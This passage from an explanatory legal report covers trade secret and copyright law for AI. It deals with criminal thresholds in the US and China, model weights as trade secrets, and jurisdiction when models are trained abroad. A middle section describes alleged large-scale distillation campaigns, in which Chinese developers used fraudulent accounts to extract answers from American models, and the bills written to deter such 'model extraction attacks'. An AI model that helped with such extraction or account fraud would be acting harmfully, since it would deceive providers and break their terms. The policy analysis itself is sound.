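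Hogan Lovells' *China updates administrative trade secret protection* describes the rules as the biggest change to administrative enforcement in almost thirty years, but says their practical effect will be clear only once officials apply them. According to China IPR, the rules do not generally reverse the burden of proof, but they do contain a limited presumption. If the suspect could have obtained the secret and used substantially the same information, officials "may" find infringement unless there is evidence of a lawful source. China IPR also stresses that departmental rules like these rank below statutes and cannot expand the law that courts apply. Few trade secret owners have used administrative enforcement so far.

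### When copying becomes a crime in China

Article 219 of China's Criminal Law punishes infringing trade secrets with up to three years in prison in "serious" circumstances and three to ten years in "particularly serious" ones. Before a 2021 amendment, prosecutors had to prove heavy losses, and the maximum sentence was seven years, according to the international law firm CMS.

In April 2025 the Supreme People's Court and the top prosecution office defined these terms. Circumstances are serious if the owner's loss or the copier's gain reaches 300,000 yuan, about $41,000. The threshold is 100,000 yuan for someone punished for a trade secret violation within the previous two years, according to China Daily's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025). Circumstances are particularly serious if the loss or gain reaches 3 million yuan, or if the violation drives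 the owner into bankruptcy.

The same interpretation counts obtaining a secret by illegal copying as "theft". If the copier has not yet used or disclosed the secret, the court may measure the loss by a reasonable licence fee, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate Issue Interpretation*. Suppose an engineer improperly copies a chip design that would cost 400,000 yuan to license, and the police catch him before he uses it or shows it to anyone. His employer still has the design and has lost no sales, but its legal loss is 400,000 yuan, which is enough for a conviction. The court can give him a lighter sentence because he did not use the design.

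Article 219-1 makes it a crime to steal, buy or illegally supply trade secrets for institutions, organisations or individuals outside China. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more than five in serious cases. National Law Review compares this offence to the American law on economic espionage, but the Chinese offence is broader because the beneficiary need not be a government. If a Chinese engineer copied files for a private company he had founded in California, Chinese prosecutors would not need evidence that a government benefited, which was missing in Ding's case.

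| Rule | What it covers | Minimum loss or gain | Maximum penalty | Who has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1832 | Taking or copying for another's economic benefit, knowing it will injure the owner | None | 10 years; $250,000 for an individual | Prosecutor |
| US section 1831 | Taking or copying to benefit a foreign government or its agents | None | 15 years; $5 million for an individual | Prosecutor |
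| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure | None | Up to three times the damages | Owner |
| China, Article 219 | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure in serious circumstances | Usually 300,000 yuan | 10 years and a fine | Prosecutor |
| China, Article 219-1 | Obtaining or supplying secrets for someone outside China | None | More than 5 years and a fine | Prosecutor |
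| China, civil claim | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure | None | Up to five times the loss or profit | Owner first, then partly the defendant |
| China, market regulators | The same conduct | None | 5 million yuan | Officials, with a limited presumption |

China's threshold excludes small cases from prosecution, while American prosecutors decide whether to bring them. Prosecutors in both countries carry the burden of proof in a criminal trial, so those in China cannot use Article 39 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law to shift it to the defendant.

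### Fourteen former Huawei engineers and managers

China's most prominent recent prosecution concerned chips designed by HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. A former employee surnamed Zhang founded a rival, Zunpai, and recruited HiSilicon engineers with high pay and shares. Some copied out technical information or took screenshots before they left. Zunpai also obtained information from two people still working at HiSilicon, and it raised several hundred million yuan from investors, according to Mondaq's *Huawei chip theft case verdict now final*.

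In April 2024, prosecutors charged 14 people in the Huawei chip theft case, which involved more than 40 items of technical information. China Fund News' *The involved valuation exceeds 300 million yuan!* (2025) reports a value of more than 300 million yuan, a thousand times the ordinary criminal threshold. All 14 pleaded guilty. On 28 July 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced one defendant, Zhang, to six years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and barred him from working in the chip industry for five years. Nobody appealed, so the verdict became final in August, according to Zhou's *Huawei chip theft case verdict now final* (2025).

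Zhang's sentence was about six times as long as Ding's, but the cases are too different to show that Chinese courts are harsher. Zhang ran a funded company whose engineers used the secrets to develop chips, whereas Chhabria thought Ding's effort was feeble. Chinese courts also convict people who take secrets from smaller companies. A June newsletter from the law firm Lifang & Partners (2026) lists a Fuzhou case in which a court convicted former employees who had taken unpublished source code to start their own business.

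### Secret weights and public web pages

A model's weights can easily pass the three-part test. Millions of people may use a chatbot, but they see only its answers, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The weights are valuable partly because competitors don't have them. The developer still has to take reasonable precautions, such as encrypting the weights, limiting which employees can access them and recording who does.

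Developers who publish their model weights give up trade secret protection for them. A leak can have nearly the same effect. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A court can punish the person who leaks a secret, but it can't make the information secret again once thousands of people have it.

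Training data is a harder case because much of it comes from public web pages, though a collection of those pages may still be secret. American law includes compilations in its definition of a trade secret, and the Chinese rules protect new information created by organising or processing public material. A developer might therefore have a trade secret in which pages it chose, how it removed the poor ones and what proportions of code, books and news it used. A competitor can still collect the same pages from the web and make its own choices.

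Secrecy can also hide infringement. A developer that trains on unauthorised copies of novels might claim that its list of sources is a trade secret, and without that list the novelists may never learn that they have a case.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, state roughly how many items the datasets contain, and disclose whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and how they cleaned it. The Act has no general exception for trade secrets. The EU also requires a summary of training data, but its legislators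 expressly told officials to take trade secrets into account.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing among other things that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its datasets too generally to show that they contained trade secrets. This is an awkward position for a developer, which must describe a secret in some detail before a court will protect it, though courts can keep such evidence confidential.

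Both sides can cite *Ruckelshaus*. A developer that releases a model in California now knows that it must publish a summary, much as Monsanto knew after 1978 that the government might use its data. A developer that released its model in 2022 had no such warning, but California had not promised it confidentiality either. xAI can also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from making tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

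A summary of training data can reveal less than a list of ingredients does. A developer could write that it used web pages from 2018 to 2025, some of them copyrighted, and removed duplicates. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that, but it would also be little help to a novelist who wants to know whether the developer copied her book. Developers' claim to compensation will grow stronger as these summaries become more useful to authors.

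### Why the law calls this theft

The strongest reason to call the taking of a trade secret theft, but not to call copyright infringement theft, is that the holder can lose the secret for good. An author whose published novel is copied keeps both the text and the copyright, but a company whose secret recipe is published can no longer stop others from learning and using it, even though it still has the recipe. *Ruckelshaus* treats this loss of control as the loss of the property itself. *Carpenter* took a similar view of a newspaper's unpublished columns, but Canada's Supreme Court did not accept the idea in *Stewart*.

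This reason doesn't explain every case the statutes cover. Ding's copies had not made Google's secrets public while they sat in his private account, but section 1832 covers the copying anyway. A better reason for punishing copying at that stage is that he had betrayed his employer's trust and a court could not undo a later disclosure. A similar reason justifies punishing someone who has broken into a house but not yet taken anything.

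Trade secret statutes use the word "theft" more loosely than ordinary theft law does. The US statute, Section 1832, puts "steals" and "copies" in separate paragraphs and calls both theft only in its title. Congress used the word just as loosely in the No Electronic Theft Act, which is about copyright. In China the crime is called infringing trade secrets, and theft is only one way of committing it. Neither country requires the prosecutor to show that the copier meant to deprive the owner of the information permanently.

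The 2025 Chinese interpretation calls the illegal copying of a trade secret "theft" and the illegal copying of books and recordings for distribution "infringement". An employee who copies his company's confidential chip manual to sell to a rival is stealing a trade secret, but if the company has already published the manual, selling copies can only infringe the copyright.

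## Is training on another model's answers theft?

A competitor can learn from an AI model whose weights are secret by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. It is an ordinary technique, but American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of using it on American models without permission, and many of the accusers call that theft.

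### Teachers and students

Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* traces the technique to work by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who used a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". If a training sentence begins "The vet examined the" and continues with "dog", ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "dog". A teacher might give "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "horse" 0.1, and the student adjusts its weights to match all three. From that one sentence, it also learns that "cat" and "horse" were plausible.

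Companies that sell chatbots mostly provide text rather than full lists of probabilities for each possible next token, so outsiders usually train on the answers. A developer might send a stronger model 100,000 maths problems, keep the worked solutions that reach the right result, and train its own model to predict them token by token. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

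Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities nobody has tested, and can run it immediately. Someone who trains on the model's answers still has to build and train their own model, and gets only an imitation that works best on the kinds of questions they asked.

Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some also distil their rivals' models. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which describes only the disputed cases.

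### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

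The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made much broader allegations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that all six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

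The next day China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

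Much of the evidence comes from companies that say they were copied or from intelligence agencies that do not publish their sources. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. DeepSeek released new versions of V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may only have got the dates wrong.

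Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This makes it hard to dismiss the accusations as groundless, though it does not show that anyone lied to get the output.

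How much distillation has helped is less certain. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But developers use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model a lot. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This is weaker evidence against the importance of distillation than it seems, because Anthropic could count only the use of its own models that it had detected.

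### Who owns an answer?

Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, does not fit the ordinary definition of theft. The developer keeps its weights and can serve customers as well as before, and the developer itself sent the answers to the distiller.

Copyright does not help the developer much either. American law requires a human author, so a machine's answer has no copyright unless a person contributed enough of the expression. That person is more likely to be the customer who wrote the question than anyone at the company that trained the model. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright in an AI-generated picture to the user who wrote the prompts. By that reasoning, a distiller might own the answers it asked for. If an answer contains a memorised passage from a novel, the novelist owns the copyright in that passage and could object to the distiller's copying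 even where the developer could not.

The developer may own copyright in its software, but a distiller never sees the code. The student model mostly learns how to solve problems and organise answers, and copyright does not protect methods. Sokhansanj opposes copyright in answers because it would let AI companies control text they did not write. He also considers patents a poor fit, and notes that the leading developers have not claimed that distillation infringes any patents.

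### Can many public answers add up to a secret?

Trade secret law is the closest thing to a law against stealing a model. It protects only secret information, but a chatbot's answers are available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj therefore thinks a trade secret claim against the distillation that American companies describe would very probably fail.

The opposing argument is that millions of answers together can reveal something that no ordinary customer could learn. *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about a database of life insurance prices, gives this argument some support. Anyone could get a free quote from Compulife's website, but a competitor had allegedly used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the trade secret claim proceed, reasoning that a compilation can be secret even if the public can see each item in it.

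Sokhansanj answers that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. The database matters because the insurance quotes already existed in it, so someone who collected enough of them had the database, or a large part of it. Claude generates its answers only when somebody asks for them, and collecting 16 million of them does not give someone its weights. A developer would have to argue that the model's way of responding is itself the secret, even though the developer sells answers that demonstrate it.

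American law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, so a distiller who lied to open an account could not easily claim to be doing lawful reverse engineering. But improper means matter only if there is a secret to get, and using a false name does not create one. If Moore's cook banned a rival from her restaurant and he came back in disguise, he would have deceived her, but he would learn nothing secret by tasting the noodles she serves to everyone else.

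The case would be different if the distiller got something that the developer hides from all its customers. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show only a summary of it. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full non-public reasoning. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the three agencies have since alleged that Chinese companies extract chains of reasoning, and that Anthropic made a similar allegation in October. If a court found that the developer had kept this reasoning hidden, the argument that any customer could see it would fail.

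### Broken terms and false names

A breach of contract is easier to show than theft. Anyone who opens an account with one of the leading American developers agrees not to use its models' answers to train competing models. But a company that trains on conversations other people have posted online has made no such agreement.

Copyright law may block a contract claim even against a customer. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed contract claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts. He held that X could not use its terms to give itself something like a copyright in what its users had written. A distiller could make the same argument about answers that nobody owns. But *ProCD* supports the developer, and answers given to one customer are less public than posts on a website. The developer would also have to prove its loss, which could be hard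 because the distiller may well have paid for every answer.

Sokhansanj objects to treating breach of contract as theft, because "theft" would then have no clear limit. For example, a customer who shared a password against the rules would also count as a thief.

Lying about one's identity could be more serious. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authority or go into parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database, though he did so for a bad reason. A customer who trains a model on answers he gets through his own account is in much the same position.

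A distiller's legal position may change once the developer has cut off his access. Sokhansanj thinks people who return under a false identity after losing access could face civil or criminal liability. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a state website to get protected records. The comparison helps prosecutors but isn't decisive, because those records were closed to anyone without the right details, whereas a distiller gets the kind of answer that is on sale to the public.

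Prosecutors could also try wire fraud, which requires a lie told to obtain money or property. It might not matter that the distiller paid for the answers, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that fraud does not require an intention to make the victim poorer. But prosecutors would still have to identify the property the distiller obtained. *Carpenter* covers a company's confidential information, and an answer on sale to any approved customer is not confidential.

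China's own law may fit better than some of these, because the rule on business data that China added to its unfair competition law in 2025 expressly covers fraud. But an American developer would have to persuade a Chinese court that answers it had sold were still its data.

### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes his allegation that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties.

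Kratsios has called the legitimate use of distillation a "vital part" of producing smaller open models. The day after he issued the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Two Republican members of the House of Representatives, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, had introduced a bill eight days before the memorandum. Apart from its name, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) does not use the word "theft". It defines a "model extraction attack" as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to replicate, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

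1. get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
2. use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
3. break terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to develop another model

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as how many questions were asked, when they were asked and how heavily they focused on particular abilities. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack.

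The bill would not create a new crime or give developers a right to sue. The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

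The third condition makes the definition very broad. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and forbid many harmless things. In the version introduced in April, a company from any foreign country becomes an "entity of concern" if it attempts such an attack. A French startup that used its own name, paid its bills and trained a small model on 500 answers against the provider's terms would therefore qualify for sanctions, while an American startup would not, because the bill covers only foreign entities. A president would be unlikely to sanction the French company, but a law about theft should not depend on the president's restraint.

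Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants officials to publish a summary of the evidence against each company they list, and wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Her definition is better than the bill's because it targets the deception that separates the disputed campaigns from ordinary practice.

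The bill's opening section also includes weights among the things that model extraction attacks acquire. A customer who asks a model questions does not receive its weights, though an intruder might take them. Existing trade secret law already covers copying the weights, so Congress would do better to treat that separately from questioning a model.

Supporters are more concerned about deterrence. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, wants penalties that make distillation "cost more than they yield". Just Security's article defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because the president can then use the threat of them in bargaining. It also warns that sanctions could burden American cloud companies and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates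 that the bill would affect few people and cost $35 million by 2031.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, shows no vote by the full House or the Senate, and in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Its supporters have also hoped to add it to the annual defence bill. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

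The government can already put companies on the Entity List, but Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not done so over distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was on the list for other reasons. Political pressure has continued to grow. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, accused Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to catch up.

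### The developers that copied first

Many people have little sympathy for these complaints because the companies making them trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Sokhansanj argues that AI developers should not be free to learn from everyone else while gaining broad new rights to stop others from learning from them. The table compares the two kinds of copying.

| | Training on unlicensed novels | Training on a rival model's answers |
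|---|---|---|
| Does the other side keep its original? | Yes | Yes |
| Does copyright protect the material? | Yes | Usually not |
| Did the copier agree to any restrictions? | Usually not | Yes, if it opened an account |
| How did the copier get the material? | From unauthorised collections, the open web or bought books | As a customer, in the disputed cases under a false identity |
| Did the copier pay? | Only for bought or licensed books | Usually for access |
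| Does the new product compete with the original? | Indirectly, by filling the market with other books | Directly |

The novelist has the stronger copyright complaint because the law protects her sentences and not the chatbot's. The AI developer has the stronger complaint about competition, since a distilled chatbot does the same job as the one it was trained on, much as Ross's search engine did the same job as Westlaw. A general chatbot does not replace any particular novel. The developer can also point to a promise that the distiller broke, while most novelists never had a chance to set terms.

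A developer can object to distillation without contradicting itself if its complaint is that the distiller lied to get access. It can still hold that anyone may train on material they obtained honestly. This is close to Alsup's decision in *Bartz*, which excused the training but not the library of downloaded books. A developer that takes this position must also accept that downloading millions of books from pirate sites was wrong.

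A developer's objection to distillation is harder to defend when the customers doing it give their real names and pay. Its complaint is then that they used its work to build a cheaper competitor, which is the same complaint novelists make about machine-written books. Developers have argued in court that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. They could still enforce their contracts against these customers, but they would have difficulty justifying an accusation of theft.

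The American government has a similar difficulty. Its security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on the output of American models in the same month that its Justice Department backed OpenAI's fair-use defence in New York. The two positions are compatible if the government objects to the use of false identities or to strengthening a foreign rival, neither of which depends on anyone owning a chatbot's answers.

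If the Chinese companies lied to open accounts, as alleged, that was wrong even if the company they lied to had once downloaded *The Lost Night* from a pirate library.

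## Whose law applies when data and models cross borders?

American copyright law can do little about a company that copies American novels in Beijing, because copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs the copying done there. An author who publishes a novel in Paris gets separate copyrights in France, Japan, the United States and other countries, and these differ in what copying they permit. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that EU courts apply the law of the country for which the author claims protection, and courts elsewhere mostly do the same.

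Location can therefore end a case before a judge considers whether the training was lawful, as it did with Getty's British claim about training.

### What the treaties require

Almost every country belongs to the Berne Convention of 1886. Under its rule of national treatment, a member must give foreign authors the same rights as its own authors. It must also give them certain minimum rights, such as control over copying. A French novelist therefore has Japanese copyright in Japan. If Japan lets companies analyse Japanese novels without permission, it may let them analyse hers too.

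The Convention's national treatment applies to authors' rights in their works, including rights beyond the treaty's minimum. The EU's database right protects a maker's investment rather than an author's work, so the EU can generally reserve it for European makers. An American company that spends millions compiling a database usually cannot claim this right.

The Convention also lets countries permit unauthorised copying only in "certain special cases", and only if it does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The three-step test in Chinese law comes from this rule. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on intellectual property, extends the test to a copyright owner's other exclusive rights.

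In 2000 a WTO panel applied the test to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel ruled against the United States because the law covered about 70% of restaurants, too many to count as a special case. The United States kept the law and paid $3.3 million to cover three years of European songwriters' losses. Only governments can bring such complaints, so a novelist who thinks a country's exception is too broad has to persuade her own government to act.

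Neither treaty mentions AI training. The panel's reasoning supports the argument that an exception for every commercial developer is too broad to be a special case. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament insists that any exception for AI must pass the test. Szpunar thinks the EU's existing mining exception passes it even when it covers AI training. That would be harder to defend in Singapore, where owners, unlike those in the EU, cannot opt out.

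TRIPS also requires countries to let businesses stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets through dishonest commercial practices. It requires criminal penalties for wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale but leaves them optional for trade secrets. The United States and China go further than the treaty requires by imprisoning people for taking trade secrets.

### French novels, a Japanese computer and German readers

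Suppose a Japanese company trains a model in Japan on French novels. It runs the model on servers in Singapore for users in Germany and publishes the weights for download in the United States.

| Act | Law that governs it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the novels and training | Japanese | Whether all the copying really took place in Japan |
| Keeping the model on a server | Singaporean | Whether the weights contain any of the novels |
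| Showing answers to users | German, including EU rules | Whether an answer reproduces protected text |
| Offering the weights for download | American | Whether the weights contain any of the novels and, if so, whether sharing them is fair use |

Quintais discusses a similar example by the German scholar Alexander Peukert. He concludes that Japanese law would govern the training, so the company probably did nothing unlawful even if it ignored the French publishers' opt-outs. He is less sure that a European court would hear the case.

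Keeping all the copying in Japan may be hard. If the company's crawler runs on a rented server in Frankfurt, it makes the first copy there, under German law. Many websites store copies of their pages around the world to make them load faster, so a page from a Paris publisher may reach the crawler from Osaka. Peukert has considered applying EU rules whenever a crawler copies from a server in the EU. Quintais thinks this would be impractical, because the EU's highest court wants a "definite and identifiable place" before it relies on a server's location.

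In Singapore, the novelist may have nothing to complain about unless the model has memorised her book. If it has, Singapore's exception for data analysis may not protect the company, because it doesn't allow copies made for analysis to be used for any other purpose.

The company does not avoid German law by running the model from Singapore. If a chatbot shows a user in Berlin two pages of the novel, the novelist can claim that the company infringed her German copyright. But she might recover only part of her loss in a German court. An Austrian photographer, Pez Hejduk, sued a German company in Austria because Austrians could see her pictures on its website. The Court of Justice let the Austrian court hear the case, but only for the damage done in Austria. That rule applies to defendants based in the EU. Against a Japanese company, the German court would use Germany's own rules on jurisdiction.

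American law would apply to the download. The novelist could sue without registering her book, because the United States requires registration before a lawsuit only for American works. But she could claim statutory damages only if she had registered in time, and many French novelists will not have. If nobody can recover her novel from the weights, she probably has no claim under American law, even if the same training would have been unlawful in California.

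The company also cannot easily confine the download to the United States. Someone in Lyon who downloads the weights makes a copy in France, where French law applies. If Getty wins its appeal, someone who imports the model into Britain might be liable even if the model contains none of the novels.

### Recital 106

Because the company offers its model to users in Germany, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires it to have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Recital 106*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, says that developers should meet this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. This is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training where copyright is weaker.

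Read literally, this means the company must respect French publishers' opt-outs in Japan. Some lawyers defend that reading as a condition for entering the European market. Rosati (2024), in *Infringing AI*, adds that mining is a step towards offering a model, not an end in itself, which links the copying abroad to the sale in Europe.

Quintais rejects this reading because a recital can explain a law but cannot create a duty. The binding article requires only compliance with EU copyright law, which does not cover copying in Japan. He also points out that copyright law treats training a model and offering it to the public as separate acts. The think tank that published his paper received money for the project from Meta and Google, which would benefit from his conclusion. However, his point about recitals is ordinary EU law.

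He is most convincing about infringement. Even if the company breached the AI Act, the novelist could not sue it for that. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or take the model off the market.

But the EU can set conditions for entering its market if legislators write them into a binding article. Its cosmetics rules, for example, can already exclude a product because its maker tested it on animals outside the EU.

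The European Parliament wants a rule of this kind for AI. It passed a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). The resolution calls for EU copyright law to apply wherever training takes place, and for the EU to bar models whose developers have not complied with that law. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) does not respond to that demand.

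A French advisory council took a similar view in December 2025, according to Paint and Painting's *Several unions of publishers and authors pursue Meta and its AI*. It concluded that French copyright applies to training abroad if the developer exploits the model in France. On that view, the novelist could sue for infringement over the copying in Japan, but the council's opinion does not bind judges. The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon, because Szpunar advised it not to answer the training questions in the Gemini case.

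### Motorola's radios

American trade secret law reaches much further abroad than American copyright law. An example is *Motorola v. Hytera*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2024. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, obtained Motorola's source code and confidential documents through people in Malaysia who downloaded them from a Motorola database. Small mistakes in Motorola's code appeared in the same places in Hytera's.

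American courts can award copyright damages for infringement abroad only if an infringement in the United States led directly to it, according to the opinion that Hytera (2025) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. Motorola kept its main database in Illinois and duplicates in other countries, including Malaysia, and its own expert did not know which server the code had come from. The judges therefore limited the copyright award, originally $136.3 million, to Hytera's American sales, and expected it to fall to perhaps a tenth of that sum. They compared Hytera to a competitor who obtains a book abroad, then reprints and sells it there, which does not infringe American copyright even if the publisher has another copy in the United States.

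Even proof that the code came from Illinois might not have been enough to win damages for infringement abroad. Two other appeals courts have refused such damages when the only American link was a download from an American server to a computer abroad. So a developer that downloads American news articles to Beijing and trains on them there would probably owe nothing under American copyright law for the training.

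The trade secret claim succeeded. The Defend Trade Secrets Act is part of a chapter of federal law that covers conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States". Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows. The judges thought that was enough and upheld an award of $407 million based on worldwide sales, two-thirds of it as punishment. Bloomberg Law's *Motorola Ices Win as Justices Let Trade Secret Law’s Reach Stand* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal in February 2025.

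Congress wrote the sentence about foreign conduct in 1996 for a criminal statute, and added the right to sue twenty years later. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) calls it surprising that the judges applied that sentence so easily to civil claims. Clifner (2026) argues that the resulting liability is out of proportion to what Hytera did in the United States. The criticism is fair, because Motorola did not have to show that the trade shows caused the foreign sales. Under the same rule, a foreign company that copied an American developer's secret weights and promoted the resulting model at a conference in Las Vegas could owe its worldwide profits.

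Collecting the money has been difficult. The judges complained that Hytera had been slow to pay the royalties it owed, had obstructed Motorola's efforts to find its assets, and had long kept quiet about a related lawsuit it had filed in Shenzhen.

### Would strict rules help China?

Developers argue that territorial copyright puts countries with strict rules at a disadvantage. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". President Trump made a similar argument that July. Lou quotes him as saying that AI must be able to use the world's knowledge "without going through the complexity of contract negotiations".

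More than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Cate Blanchett and Ron Howard, answered OpenAI and Google in an open letter that March. They wrote that American leadership in AI must not harm the country's creative industries, which also earn money and build American influence abroad. They argued that such valuable companies could negotiate licences as other businesses do.

OpenAI is right that the rules would apply unevenly. If American judges rejected fair use, developers in California would have to pay to train on copyrighted work, while American copyright law would not apply to training in Beijing. Chinese law does not clearly permit such training either, but the damages awarded so far in Chinese AI cases have been small.

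The size of the disadvantage is less clear. As a rough guide, at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per book for three years, licensing all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. A startup could not pay that, but the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. The argument is stronger for web pages, which have millions of owners, although a collective licence could cover those too.

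Another answer is to apply the same rules to every model on sale in a country, wherever it was trained. Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a leaflet from a society that collects royalties for songwriters, asks for this in the EU. Such a rule would remove a Chinese developer's advantage in Europe, but not in Brazil or Indonesia. Officials would also need to know what the developer had copied. The European Parliament suggests presuming that developers who do not disclose their sources used protected works. But nobody could easily stop Europeans from running a Chinese model whose weights they had already downloaded.

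European technology companies also object to the Parliament's plan. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports their warning that stricter safeguards could place crippling burdens on European developers. Even if the rules apply equally, they could hurt European companies more than their American rivals, because a startup in Paris probably depends on European customers, while a large American company can release a model elsewhere first.

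### Do developers move?

There is little evidence that developers move their training to escape copyright law. The law firm Freshfields calls it a theoretical possibility that a developer could train a model in a lenient country and then sell it worldwide. Stability AI, which is based in London, says it trained Stable Diffusion in the United States, but it rented Amazon's computers there, so copyright need not have been the reason. The largest American developers do most of their training in the United States, where the law is uncertain, although Japan and Singapore have offered clearer permission for years. Access to electricity, chips and engineers probably matters more to them than copyright law.

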